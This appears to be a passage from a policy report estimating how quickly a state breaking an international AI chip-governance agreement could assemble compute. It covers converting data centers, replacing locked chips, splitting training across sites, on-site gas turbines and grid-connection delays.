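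Even if the three-month figure is right, it covers only the structure, not a working cluster. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* describes the campus on August 31, 2026, using infrared video from a drone. Four of the six southern tents were running, and the gas plant that supplies them had about 139 MW of turbines in operation, or at most 35 MW for each running tent. Twelve tents in the north looked finished but were not yet connected to their power plants. If they are the same size as the southern ones, Meta had finished buildings for roughly 400 MW that it could not yet switch on, because faster construction had made the power supply the bottleneck.

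The tents are less reliable than conventional data centers. Patel and colleagues saw no backup generators and thought Meta might have to shut down some work on the hottest summer days. The tents are also less sturdy than steel and concrete, and they hold chips that cost about $60,000 each, according to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*. Frequent outages would be a serious problem for a service with millions of users, but less so for training, because the software regularly saves its progress and can resume from there. A state that wanted one large training run could accept most of these drawbacks.

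### Taking over a working data center

Meta has also filled ordinary data centers with AI chips. In late 2023 it built two clusters of 24,000 H100s, each sized to use all the power of one data center building. Its researchers soon wanted far more chips. Meta (2025) says it then emptied five working data centers and installed a single cluster of 129,000 H100s in them, "all in a matter of months", but doesn't say how many months. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the ratio at Colossus 1, the cluster would need about 180 MW.

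Meta's New Albany campus was a conventional data center from 2017 until the company converted it to AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that the campus had 471 MW of IT power by the start of October 2026, about 20 months later. Only part of that capacity is in the old halls, and the rest is in tents, newer buildings and space that Meta rents in other companies' data centers.

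Most developers avoid such conversions. Bisnow's sources say that refitting an older data center for AI is almost never worthwhile. AI racks now commonly use as much as 200 kilowatts, far more than older halls were designed for. Ferguson calls the work "super expensive" even in halls five or six years old, and says it will not happen in a hall that still has customers. But Jay Brummett, a consultant, says the largest technology companies are an exception because they sometimes value time over cost. A government in a hurry to break out would also value time over cost, and it could order the customers to leave. It would then have to move their work elsewhere or let their services stop.

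A government could instead take over a data center that already runs AI. If the chips there are ungoverned, it can use them at once, with no wait for construction. If the chips are locked, it gains the building, power and cooling but still needs usable chips.

### A lock on the chips leaves the building usable

A lock stops a chip from computing, but the substation, chillers and building still work. A state with a data center full of unusable chips could replace them, which would shrink its delay to the time it needs to obtain and install the new ones. This is an inference from how data centers work, not a published finding about chip locks.

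In the invented schedule used earlier to explain the critical path, the chips arrived in month 8, the power in month 12, and the project finished in month 15. If the building, power and cooling were ready from the start, the project would finish in month 11, provided crews removed the old machines while waiting for the new ones. A ready-made facility would save no time if the chips were going to arrive last anyway.

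The argument also depends on the replacements suiting the hall. Rack power should cause little trouble if the new machines resemble the old ones, since a hall that can power 100-kilowatt racks can also power racks that draw less. Less efficient chips would fit but would provide less computing capacity. Colossus 2 has about 0.84 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, while Huawei's Horinger site has about 2.1. At those ratios, a state that replaced Nvidia's chips with Huawei's would get about 40 percent of the computing capacity from the same power. Much denser racks would be harder to accommodate. Nvidia expects future racks to draw a megawatt each, and most halls can supply only a narrow range of voltages, so the state might have to replace much of the electrical equipment.

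Cooling is a tighter constraint. In a liquid-cooled hall, replacement servers need plates and connectors that match the pipes. Air-cooled servers would release their heat into the room, where the fans might not keep up. Meta had to fit liquid-cooled servers into older halls that have no liquid supply. It puts two racks with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips between four racks of equipment that use the room's air to cool the liquid. The six racks draw about 140 kilowatts, or 23 per rack position. This takes three times the floor space of the two server racks alone but does not require a new building.

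Rack weight is a problem mainly in older data centers. A full AI rack can weigh as much as a Ford F-150 pickup truck, far more than the floors in those buildings can carry. A hall that already holds such racks can hold others of the same weight.

Epoch AI puts the typical price of an AI data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is IT hardware. A state that discarded a facility's locked chips would write off about two-thirds of what the facility had cost. But it would have to buy replacements at any site, and reusing the old facility would save construction time and most of the other $14 billion. Its main loss would be the computing that the other keyholders might have gone on authorizing.

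The argument therefore holds well for data centers built for AI, as long as the replacements are similar to the chips removed. A country that hosts 2 GW of governed chips also has 2 GW of finished facilities, so the designers of a multi-keyholder agreement should not count construction time as part of the delay. They could limit the problem by spreading the governed chips across several countries.

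### Many small sites in place of one large one

A state without a large site could combine small ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, which could be used together instead of a single cluster of 100,000. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW of power.

That figure is a little low for a whole facility. According to Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta*, a small xAI site runs 12,448 chips on 17 MW of IT power. At that ratio, 5,000 chips need 6.8 MW, or 9.6 MW of facility power with a PUE of 1.4. Many existing buildings could still supply that much power. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW. They also cite a 2024 figure that more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to work other than AI.

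Working at this size removes the slowest steps, because the buildings already have power and don't need a new transmission line or power plant. Crews can work at all 20 sites at once, and a delay at one site holds up only a twentieth of the chips. Older halls would suit H100s better than they suit the newest racks, because some H100 servers use air cooling.

Splitting the chips across sites works less well for the largest clusters. Matching the 1.475 million H100e at Colossus 2 would take 295 sites with 5,000 H100s each, more than half of the world's 500 data centers that large. Using chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 would cut the number to about 180, but older halls would need changes to cool them. Few countries have that many data centers of this size.

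The separation also makes training less efficient. In the usual method, each group of chips works through its own share of the data, and all the groups combine their results before taking the next step. If the connections between them are slow, the chips sit idle. According to slides from a talk by Meta (2025), power constraints often force the company to spread chips over large distances. More data is then in transit at any moment, and much of it can arrive out of order, which standard networking methods handle badly. Researchers have found ways to train with less frequent exchanges, which would let sites use slower links.

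Large companies already train across buildings, and sometimes across sites. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained its first Gemini models in several data centers and found its network fast enough for the usual training method. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a network layer that connects thousands of chips across data centers and regions. Distance matters less in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves through trial and feedback, because distant data centers can contribute without staying synchronized, as Patel and colleagues point out.

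It is harder to establish how much efficiency a cluster loses when its buildings are far apart. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports the "goodput" of Meta's recent training runs, which is roughly the share of a cluster's time that goes into useful work. Goodput was above 85 percent in pre-training, the long first stage of training, and above 90 percent in reinforcement learning. Those are good results for a cluster spread over several buildings, but they don't isolate the effect of distance, because the buildings are in one region and goodput also depends heavily on how often hardware fails.

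For sites farther apart, Scher and Thiergart suppose that a run split among 20 sites might need 30 percent more computing, a figure they offer as an illustration and did not measure. If it were right, a three-month training run would take almost four months on the same number of chips. That delay is small for a state that would otherwise spend a year or more building a large site. To finish in the original three months, the state would need 26 sites and 130,000 chips instead of 20 sites and 100,000. Splitting a cluster therefore suits a state that has plenty of chips but no single site large enough for them, and it makes a shortage of chips worse.

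## Generating electricity at the site

A site that makes its own electricity has to pay for generators, spares, a fuel supply and staff, costs that thousands of customers share on the public grid. AI companies generate their own power anyway because generators can arrive years before a grid connection. Cleanview contrasts the four months xAI took at Colossus 1 with waits of more than five years for grid power in places like Virginia. In the Carnegie study's American sample, sites with their own generation opened a year sooner on average.

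xAI found turbines to rent when it needed them. Many companies have since copied its approach, so a government that broke an agreement today would face more competition for the same machines.

### Gas turbines

A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air, and the hot exhaust spins a shaft that drives a generator. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust then boils water for a steam turbine. Together the two turbines turn 60 percent or slightly more of the fuel's energy into electricity, the highest efficiency of any gas plant.

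The gas turbines in such plants usually produce 300 MW or more. xAI has ordered five 380 MW turbines from the Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility, for a total of 1.9 GW. Turbines this large are awkward for an isolated site because a 1 GW data center would need three running and a fourth in case one failed, so a quarter of the equipment would be a spare. They are also slow to install. GE Vernova (2026), one of the three main manufacturers, told investors in July that a large turbine can need 18 months on site after it leaves the factory.

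Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive generators. Most produce 30 to 50 MW at an efficiency of about 40 percent. They arrive largely assembled, and GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said they could be running in about six months. Industrial turbines of similar size come from the oil and gas industry, which uses them to drive pumps and compressors. xAI has chosen two models from Caterpillar's Solar Turbines business, the 16.5 MW Titan 130 and the 35 MW Titan 350. Their efficiency is between 35 and 40 percent.

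Manufacturers also mount some of these machines on trailers. A trailer-mounted turbine needs little more than a level surface, a gas line and a cable, so crews can connect one within weeks. Cleanview's timeline shows xAI adding 19 of them, totaling about 500 MW, between March and May 2026. At that pace, a gigawatt would take about six months. These turbines are noisy and polluting, and few are available to rent.

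### Engines, fuel cells and solar power

Piston engines work like truck engines but run on gas and produce between 2 and 20 MW each. They convert 40 to 50 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, more than a small turbine does, and lose less output in hot weather. But a large site needs a hundred or more of them, and they have many moving parts to maintain.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They are quiet, and the type used at data centers reaches 50 to 60 percent efficiency when new. Each cabinet produces only a few hundred kilowatts, so a gigawatt would take about 3,000 cabinets. Delivery can be fast. In 2025 Bloom Energy, the main supplier, promised to power an entire data center for Oracle within 90 days. But the cells wear out. GE Vernova's Strazik called their lifetime "the fundamental question with fuel cells generally", and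 the company is spending 2026 testing its own cells before it discusses sales with customers in 2027.

Solar panels and batteries need no fuel, and factories already mass-produce them, but a large cluster would need a huge number of both. Even in a sunny region, panels average only about a quarter of their rated output, so a steady gigawatt requires at least 4 GW of panels, covering nearly 40 square miles. Fourteen hours without useful sun would require 14 gigawatt-hours of storage, or about 3,600 Tesla Megapacks, five times as many as are visible in the July image of Colossus 2. Cloudy weeks would require still more, or backup gas generators.

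In *AI is going to run out of power*, Horton (2026), a former British energy official, accepts that solar power and batteries could supply 100 MW sites quickly but rejects them for gigawatt sites. Horton argues that every large power network needs custom-made high-voltage transformers, which have recently taken five years or more to arrive. This claim is too broad to apply to all private networks. According to Cleanview, the turbines in Southaven supply Colossus 2 over medium-voltage lines, and the plant had reached about 1.3 GW after less than a year. Horton's argument is stronger for solar power, because a farm of 40 square miles has to carry its electricity much farther.

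### The queue for large turbines

*Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) gives 2031 as GE Vernova's delivery date for a large turbine ordered now, and Utility Dive reports that the company is taking reservations for that year. Strazik gave no delivery date for a new order on the July call, but his figures also suggest 2031. He expected most of the company's production through 2030, and more than half of 2031's, to be sold by the end of 2026. A few slots before 2031 may therefore still be available.

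The company's order book supports the date. In October GE Vernova (2026) reported 122 GW of gas turbines under contract, up from 116 GW in July, and expected at least 130 GW by the end of the year. Its factories are now making turbines at a rate of 20 GW a year, and it plans to reach 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output in 2029 is the same as in 2028, the factories will produce 98 GW from 2027 through 2030, well below the 130 GW expected to be under contract.

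Strazik said that turbines shipped in 2030 and 2031 would not start up until 2032 and 2033. A government that ordered its first large turbine today would probably wait six years or more for the electricity.

GE Vernova's competitors also have large backlogs. Jaffe reports that Siemens Energy has a backlog of 69 GW and a wait of about three years, while S&P Global reports that it is "booked out" until its 2028 fiscal year and is quickly filling its slots for 2029 and 2030. Mitsubishi, the third big manufacturer, had a backlog of 32 to 35 GW in August and plans to double its 2024 production capacity. Utility Dive reports that all three companies are booked four to five years ahead, and Horton writes that waits of more than five years are common. These estimates partly measure different things, since a company can have some slots open in three years but sign most of its new contracts for later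 delivery. Three to five years is a reasonable range for delivery.

New factory capacity will not help soon. GE Vernova is installing about 400 machines in its gas turbine factories, but the extra metal castings and forgings for its 2028 production increase will not start to arrive until 2027. Manufacturers also have reason to be careful about expanding, because a factory lasts longer than a boom in demand. An analyst quoted by Jaffe thinks the expansion to 30 GW will depend on firm orders.

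The queue is somewhat flexible. In July, 63 of GE Vernova's 116 GW were slot reservations, which customers had paid for but had not yet turned into orders. GE Vernova accepts an order only when the customer has a firm schedule, including a gas pipeline and a construction contractor. Some customers will not be ready in time, and a rich buyer might persuade them to give up their places. Siemens Energy's customers already pay extra for faster delivery, according to S&P Global.

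### Why small units arrive sooner

Small turbines and engines avoid part of this queue because more companies make them and they don't need the very large castings that limit production of the biggest machines. Some also come from existing stock. Rental companies own fleets of trailer-mounted turbines, and the American company ProEnergy builds a 50 MW unit around used airliner engines.

Production of small machines can also grow faster. Caterpillar (2026) is raising its turbine capacity to two and a half times the 2024 level. To do so sooner, it converted a Kansas construction-tool factory in under 12 months and now packages the Titan 130 turbine there. It is also bringing back a 10 MW gas engine that it stopped making in 2022 for lack of demand. Shipments should begin in the last quarter of 2026, and production capacity should be about 1.5 GW. If that is a yearly figure, one gigawatt-scale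 site would use most of a year's output.

In Strazik's example, an aeroderivative turbine ships 24 months before a large one. It also takes about a year less to install, so the customer would have power three years earlier. Many customers now order both and use the small turbines until the large ones are ready.

Small units are running short too. GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivative turbines in the second quarter of 2026 and shipped 16. At 50 MW each, those 16 total 800 MW, less than a single gigawatt site needs. Some of Caterpillar's energy customers are placing orders for as late as 2030, although that may partly reflect long-term planning. Horton reports that portable turbines are also taking longer to get as more data centers want them.

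xAI alone has taken a large share of the rental market. Cleanview says it accounts for about 1,140 MW, or 67 percent, of the order book of Solaris, its main turbine rental partner. In April 2026 its parent company, SpaceX, agreed to buy about $2 billion worth of mobile turbines. A second builder could not have rented the same machines, and neither could a government, unless it seized them or forced its way to the front of the queue (see "What a government can speed up by compulsion").

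| Option | Typical unit | Delivery, late 2026 | Installation | Efficiency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle turbine | 300 MW or more | 3 to 5 years | Up to 18 months | 60% or more | Longest queue |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30 to 50 MW | Perhaps 2 years sooner than a large turbine | About 6 months | About 40% | Orders far exceed shipments |
| Industrial turbine | 16 to 35 MW | Varies; some orders are for 2030 | Months | 35 to 40% | High fuel use |
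| Trailer-mounted turbine | 16 to 35 MW | At once if one is free to rent | Weeks | 35 to 40% | Small fleet, pollution |
| Piston engine | 2 to 20 MW | Caterpillar's 10 MW model ships from late 2026 | Months | 40 to 50% | Many units to maintain |
| Fuel cell | A few hundred kW | About 3 months, as promised in 2025 | Included in the 3 months | 50 to 60% | Cells wear out |
| Solar with batteries | Any size | Months | About a year for a large farm | No fuel | Land, winter and clouds |

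The installation times are for single units or small groups, and the efficiencies are approximate values for new equipment. If a project has to open within about a year, only the trailer-mounted turbines, engines and fuel cells look realistic, unless the builder already has other machines on order.

### A gigawatt from small turbines

Supplying 1 GW of facility power to a site with no grid connection takes 61 units of 16.5 MW, 29 of 35 MW or 20 of 50 MW. The site also needs spares, because some units will always be broken or under maintenance.

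If each unit is out of service 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that no more than *s* of *n* units are out at once is

P = sum over *i* from 0 to *s* of C(*n*, *i*) × 0.05^*i* × 0.95^(*n* − *i*)

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* units from *n*. The table shows the smallest number of spares that makes this chance at least 99 percent.

| Unit size | Needed for 1 GW | Spares | Total units | Total capacity | Gas burned per day |
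|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5 MW | 61 | 8 | 69 | 1,139 MW | 250 million cubic feet |
| 35 MW | 29 | 5 | 34 | 1,190 MW | 220 million cubic feet |
| 50 MW | 20 | 4 | 24 | 1,200 MW | 220 million cubic feet |

A plant with small units needs less spare capacity because each failure removes less power. With the 16.5 MW units, 14 percent spare capacity is enough to meet demand in 99 percent of hours, while a plant with four 380 MW turbines has 52 percent. In the remaining 1 percent of hours, about 88 a year, the site would usually be short by a single unit and could slow some of its chips.

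Hot weather is a bigger problem. Warm air is thinner, so a turbine can lose a tenth or more of its output on a summer afternoon, when cooling needs the most electricity. A site in a hot climate would need about a tenth more units than the table shows.

### Gas supply

Generating one gigawatt with the 16.5 MW turbines takes about 250 million cubic feet of gas a day, roughly what 1.5 million American homes with gas use on average. One gigawatt for a day is 24,000 megawatt-hours, which requires 68,600 megawatt-hours of heat at the turbines' 35 percent efficiency. A million cubic feet of gas releases about 274 megawatt-hours of heat. Turbines with 40 percent efficiency would need 220 million cubic feet a day, and a combined-cycle plant about 145 million.

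The extra fuel is expensive, but it costs far less than a long delay would. At an assumed gas price of $4 per thousand cubic feet, the small turbines would cost about $150 million a year more to run than a combined-cycle plant. The Carnegie study's estimate of the cost of a one-year delay, scaled up to a gigawatt, would be $5.5 billion.

Getting the gas to the site is harder. Delivering 250 million cubic feet a day requires a high-pressure pipeline about 16 inches wide if it runs 15 miles, or 20 inches wide if it runs 50 miles. Ordinary neighborhood gas lines carry far less. Trucks can't replace a pipeline because a tanker of liquefied gas carries the equivalent of about 0.8 million cubic feet, so one would have to arrive about every five minutes, day and night.

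A builder therefore has to choose a site near a large pipeline with spare capacity or build a connection to one. Crews can lay a short pipe in months, but the route needs permits and landowners' consent. A state agency blocked the pipeline for the Stargate project on New Mexico's border. At Colossus 2, xAI avoided the problem by sending electricity to the data center instead of gas. A government could probably force a route through, but the pipeline would still be a single point of failure, because a site that burns this much gas can store only a small reserve.

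### Load swings and batteries

A training run's electricity demand can rise and fall sharply within a second. Chips that train a model together draw close to full power while they calculate and much less while they exchange results. Because they work in step, the changes add up across the cluster. Demand can also drop suddenly when the software saves its progress or a fault stops the run.

On a large grid, thousands of heavy spinning generators absorb such changes, but an isolated plant has only its own generators. When demand jumps, its turbines slow down until they burn more gas, which takes seconds, and the frequency of the current falls with their speed. If the frequency moves too far from its normal value, protective equipment disconnects the generators to prevent damage, and the site loses power.

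Batteries can respond within a fraction of a second, charging when demand drops and discharging when it rises, so the load on the turbines stays nearly constant. If a site's demand alternates every second between 700 MW and 1,000 MW while its turbines produce a steady 850 MW, the batteries must supply 150 MW for one second and absorb 150 MW the next. That is only about 42 kilowatt-hours each time, less than most electric cars store, so the number of batteries needed depends on how much power they can deliver at once. Cleanview estimates that 119 Megapacks at Colossus 1 provide about 120 MW. At that ratio, the site in this example would need about 150 Megapacks.

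The same batteries give operators time to start a spare turbine when one fails. Covering a lost 35 MW unit for ten minutes takes about 6 megawatt-hours. Two Megapacks could store that much energy, but it would take about 35 to deliver it fast enough.

A builder without enough batteries can program the chips to do useless calculations when they would otherwise be idle, which keeps demand steady but wastes electricity. Load swings are an engineering problem, but they are unlikely to delay a determined builder for long.

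### How much on-site generation is running

Far more on-site generation is planned than has been built. Cleanview counted about 1.3 GW of turbines for Colossus 2 in May 2026 and 198 MW still at Colossus 1, and Meta's Prometheus campus had about 139 MW operating at its southern tents in August. These three sites total about 1.6 GW, four-fifths of it at Colossus 2. Total operating capacity is higher, since other sites, including Abilene, also have their own turbines.

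GE Vernova said in July that about 20 percent of its business under contract was for data centers. If that share is measured in gigawatts, it comes to about 23 GW of turbines from one manufacturer. Some of those turbines will probably supply the grid instead of a single site, and some reservations may never become orders. Even half of that 23 GW would be about seven times the operating capacity at the three sites.

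xAI shows the same gap on a smaller scale. In mid-May it had yet to install the 1.2 GW of permanent generators approved for Southaven, and another 1.9 GW was on order from Doosan. A permit or an order is therefore weak evidence that a state or company could power a cluster soon. Turbines on the ground are much better evidence, and satellites can count them.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear reactors suit data centers because they run day and night and need refueling only every year or two, but they take far too long to build for a breakout. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, each took more than ten years from first concrete to commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. The four at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates each took about eight to nine years. Chinese builders, the fastest in recent years, usually need five to seven years.

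Smaller reactors may eventually be quicker to build, because factories could make more of the parts. GE Vernova is building its first in Ontario and has signed early agreements for others in the United States, but nobody has yet shown that such reactors can be built quickly in large numbers.

Restarting a closed nuclear plant is faster, but still slow compared with AI construction. The owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan asked regulators in 2023 to let it reopen and received the main approvals in July 2025. Constellation announced in September 2024 that it would restart a reactor at Three Mile Island to supply Microsoft, and was aiming for 2027. Few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. The reactors most useful to a state in a hurry are those already running, because it could redirect their electricity from other customers.

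## Drawing electricity from the grid

A government that redirects the output of a running reactor still has to get the electricity to the AI site, usually over the public grid. Delivering a gigawatt to one particular place can take years, although the quantity is seldom the main problem in a large country. American demand peaks at about 777 GW in summer, so a gigawatt is about 0.13% of what the country's grids already carry.

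### The steps of a grid connection

The customer applies to the local utility, stating how much power it wants, where and by when. Engineers at the utility or the regional grid operator add the new demand to a computer model of the network and calculate the flow on every line. The model has to cover a wide area because electricity flows along every available path, so a new user can overload a line many miles away. They then repeat the calculation with each important line, transformer and power plant out of service in turn, because the network has to keep working when any one of them fails.

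Suppose two lines, each able to carry 600 MW, supply a town that uses 500 MW at its peak, and a company wants to add a 300 MW data center. Together, the two lines could carry the combined 800 MW. But if one failed, the other would have to carry 200 MW more than its limit. The study would therefore show that an upgrade, such as a third line, was needed before the data center could draw its full 300 MW.

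Other common upgrades are higher-capacity wires on existing towers, larger transformers and new circuit breakers. Once the customer and the utility agree on who pays, crews build the upgrades and a substation at the site. In the last step, energization, engineers test the protective equipment, connect the substation to the live grid and raise the load in stages. Crews can build the data center in the meantime.

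### The queues for power plants and for large users

Reports of long waits for the grid often confuse power plants waiting to supply electricity with customers waiting to use it. The better statistics are for power plants. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) gives a median wait in the United States of under 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Projects that opened in 2025 took a median of five years from request to commercial operation (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). About 2,600 GW of proposed plants and storage are now waiting, more than twice the capacity of all existing ones, though *The U.S. power grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck, Goldman warns* (Mills, 2026) adds that many may never be built.

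That queue affects an AI site indirectly, by slowing the growth of supply. The site itself waits with other large users, whose waiting times are less well documented. In the worst cases, some utilities report delays of up to 7 to 10 years, according to *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025). The Carnegie study's average for American sites on the grid is much shorter, at 25 months, but it leaves out projects that are still waiting. Companies typically ask for power within two years, but Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that she expects 50 to 60 percent of data center projects to take longer than the one or two years they hope for.

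Texas has an especially long queue for grid connections. In June 2026, its grid operator, ERCOT, had 438 GW of requests from large users, almost 90 percent of it for data centers, and the state approved a new process that handles projects in batches, starting with Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By August, requests had reached an estimated 474 GW, and the governor ordered an audit of every data center in the queue, which delayed the first batch (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Developers that fail to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*).

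The Texas requests equal about 60 percent of the country's summer peak, so developers cannot seriously expect to build most of them soon. Speculative requests still delay real projects, because engineers have to study them and may have to redo later studies when one drops out. A government could avoid this delay by choosing one project and studying it first. How soon that project could draw power would then depend on the upgrades and the equipment.

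### Why a large transformer takes so long

A transformer consists mainly of coils of wire around a steel core. Those that serve data centers can be as big as a small house and weigh several hundred tons, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026).

Manufacturers design each large transformer for the voltages and capacity of its site. They build the core from thin sheets of a grade of electrical steel that only a few mills produce, and wind the coils from insulated copper, much of it by hand. They dry the assembled coils in an oven, because moisture would ruin the insulation, and then put them in a tank of oil. They also test each transformer, including at voltages well above normal. If it fails a test, workers may have to take it apart.

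Several inputs to transformers are scarce. According to Dunlop (2026, *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid*), the mills that make the core steel are at full capacity. Bushings, the insulated terminals that carry current through the wall of the tank, have a two-year wait (Patel, 2026, *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*). *Making the connection* (Wood Mackenzie, 2025) also reports shortages of suitable copper wire and skilled workers.

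Even so, much of the wait is for a turn at the factory. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* gives an average wait of around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 in 2024. Most of the extra 70 weeks probably comes from crowded factories and late parts, since transformers did not become twice as hard to make in three years. Patrick Tarver, a broker quoted in POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, says he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. He attributes longer waits to utilities buying only from familiar manufacturers. Tarver has a commercial interest in quoting short waits, but his figure is close to the 2021 average. A government that could put its order first might therefore wait about a year.

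The average waits most often quoted in 2026 are 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the step-up transformers that connect power plants to the grid. Both figures come from Wood Mackenzie's survey for the second quarter of 2025, though Global Data Center Hub presents them as current and Wood Mackenzie rounds the second to 143. Newer figures are mostly ranges. The American Public Power Association cites a 2026 Wood Mackenzie report that gives 18 to 36 months for critical electrical equipment. Analysts at the consulting firm PwC put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years, according to pv magazine (2026), while Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. The 2025 averages, equal to about 29 and 33 months, are still a reasonable guide.

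Transformer supply should improve. Siemens Energy expects to start making large transformers in North Carolina in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy is due to finish the country's largest plant for them in Virginia by 2028. Buyers are also turning to manufacturers in Turkey, China, South Korea and India, according to Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*. American buyers may have less access to these manufacturers, because new restrictions on foreign-made grid equipment could disrupt a trade that has brought in more than $22 billion of imports since 2025, as Kizhakedath (2026) reports in *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market*.

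A single AI site needs few large transformers. Four of 300 MW each could supply a gigawatt, with a fifth as a spare. A government would find it much easier to take five from other projects than to get factories to build them faster, provided it could find units with the right voltages.

Switchgear can delay a site that already has its transformers. Wood Mackenzie gives an average wait of 44 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, but data centers often need models that take longer. Giga Energy, an equipment vendor, cites contractors' reports from early 2026 of waits of about 52 weeks for standard switchboards, more than 84 weeks for ones with power circuit breakers, and almost two to three years for medium-voltage gear built for data centers. The company benefits when customers order early, so these figures may be too high. High-voltage circuit breakers, which protect the connection to the grid,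 had a wait of 151 weeks in late 2023. On-site turbines let a builder avoid the largest transformers, but the site still needs switchgear.

### Cutting demand for a few hours a year

Utilities build their systems for the few hours when customers use the most electricity. Norris and colleagues found that average demand ranged from 43 to 61 percent of peak demand across 22 American grid regions. Many power plants and lines therefore have spare capacity for most of the year.

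A conventional connection study gives a new user little benefit from this, because it assumes the user will draw full power in the worst hour. A user that agrees to cut back in such hours can often connect before the upgrades are finished. In the example of the town, the data center could draw 300 MW immediately if it promised to cut its draw by 200 MW within minutes of a line failure at peak demand. It could run generators or batteries to make up the difference, slow its chips, or move work to another site.

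Norris and colleagues estimated how much new demand could fit on the existing system in this way. Their 22 regions cover 95 percent of the country's summer peak. For each region, they took hourly demand from 2016 through 2024 and used the highest summer and winter demand in those years as the limits for each season. They then added a constant new load to every hour and assumed that the new users would cut whatever went over the limit. If the limit is 100 GW, existing users need 97 GW and new users want 5 GW, the new users have to give up 2 GW for that hour. Over a year:

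curtailment rate = sum over all hours of max(0, *D* + *L* − *P*) ÷ (*L* × hours in the year)

Here *D* is existing demand in a given hour, *L* is the new load and *P* is the seasonal limit. For each region, the researchers looked for the value of *L* that made the average rate over the nine years equal a chosen level.

| Curtailment rate | New load that fits | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
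|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

On average, the new users keep at least half of their power in 88 percent of the hours when it is cut. A site that loses 1 percent of its annual electricity to these cuts loses the equivalent of 88 hours at full power. Even if all 88 hours fell within a single three-month training run, they would lengthen it by less than four days.

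The study compares total demand with total supply in each region but does not model the power lines, which is the main objection to it. Norris and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading their results as the load that could connect without upgrades. A site could cut its use whenever the region is short of power and still overload the one line that serves it. A large, sudden cut could also upset the local voltage. On the other hand, they left out the reserve plants that utilities keep beyond what past peaks required, so total supply may be larger than they assumed.

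The room on the grid also varies widely by region. At a rate of 0.5 percent, there is room for 17.8 GW in PJM, the grid that runs from New Jersey to Illinois, but only 2.8 GW in one of Duke Energy's areas in the Carolinas and 0.9 GW in the area of Portland General Electric, a utility in Oregon. All new users in a region have to share that room. Texas has room for 10 GW at the same rate, but one Texas utility, CenterPoint, expects 14 GW of projects to qualify for the first batch, according to *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection* (Walton, 2026). Flexibility can therefore save years for the first few sites in a region, but not for everyone in the queue.

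Google has already agreed with TVA and with Indiana Michigan Power to shift or reduce its data centers' demand when the grid is under strain, as the Nicholas Institute at Duke notes. Federal regulators have approved a service that lets large users in the central United States connect without a guarantee of constant power, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*.

### Taking power from other users

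A government could also run the AI site at full power all year and make other users cut back instead. How much they would notice depends on the size of the grid. The table uses approximate recent demand figures.

| Country | Peak demand | 1 GW as a share of peak | Average demand | 1 GW as a share of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 777 GW | 0.13% | 480 GW | 0.2% |
| Great Britain | 47 GW | 2% | 30 GW | 3% |
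| Ireland | 6 GW | 17% | 4 GW | 25% |

The United States could supply a gigawatt with little strain, but all of it would have to come from one of the country's three main grids, because the links between them are weak. The Duke results suggest that the country could add 76 GW of new load with some cuts in an average of 85 hours a year, so a single gigawatt would need far smaller cuts. The rest of the time, power plants that normally stand idle could supply it if they had the fuel. China's grid is larger still (see "China's electricity supply and its pace of building"). Great Britain could also supply a gigawatt, but might have to ask factories to shut down on cold winter evenings.

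In Ireland, supplying a gigawatt to one site would mean taking electricity from other users. Data centers already use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, so the government would probably cut off other data centers first. A site that large would also endanger a small grid. Operators keep enough reserve to survive the sudden loss of their largest power plant or cable, which in a small country may be only a few hundred megawatts. If a fault disconnected a gigawatt site, the surplus electricity could push the grid's frequency so high that power plants shut down to avoid damage.

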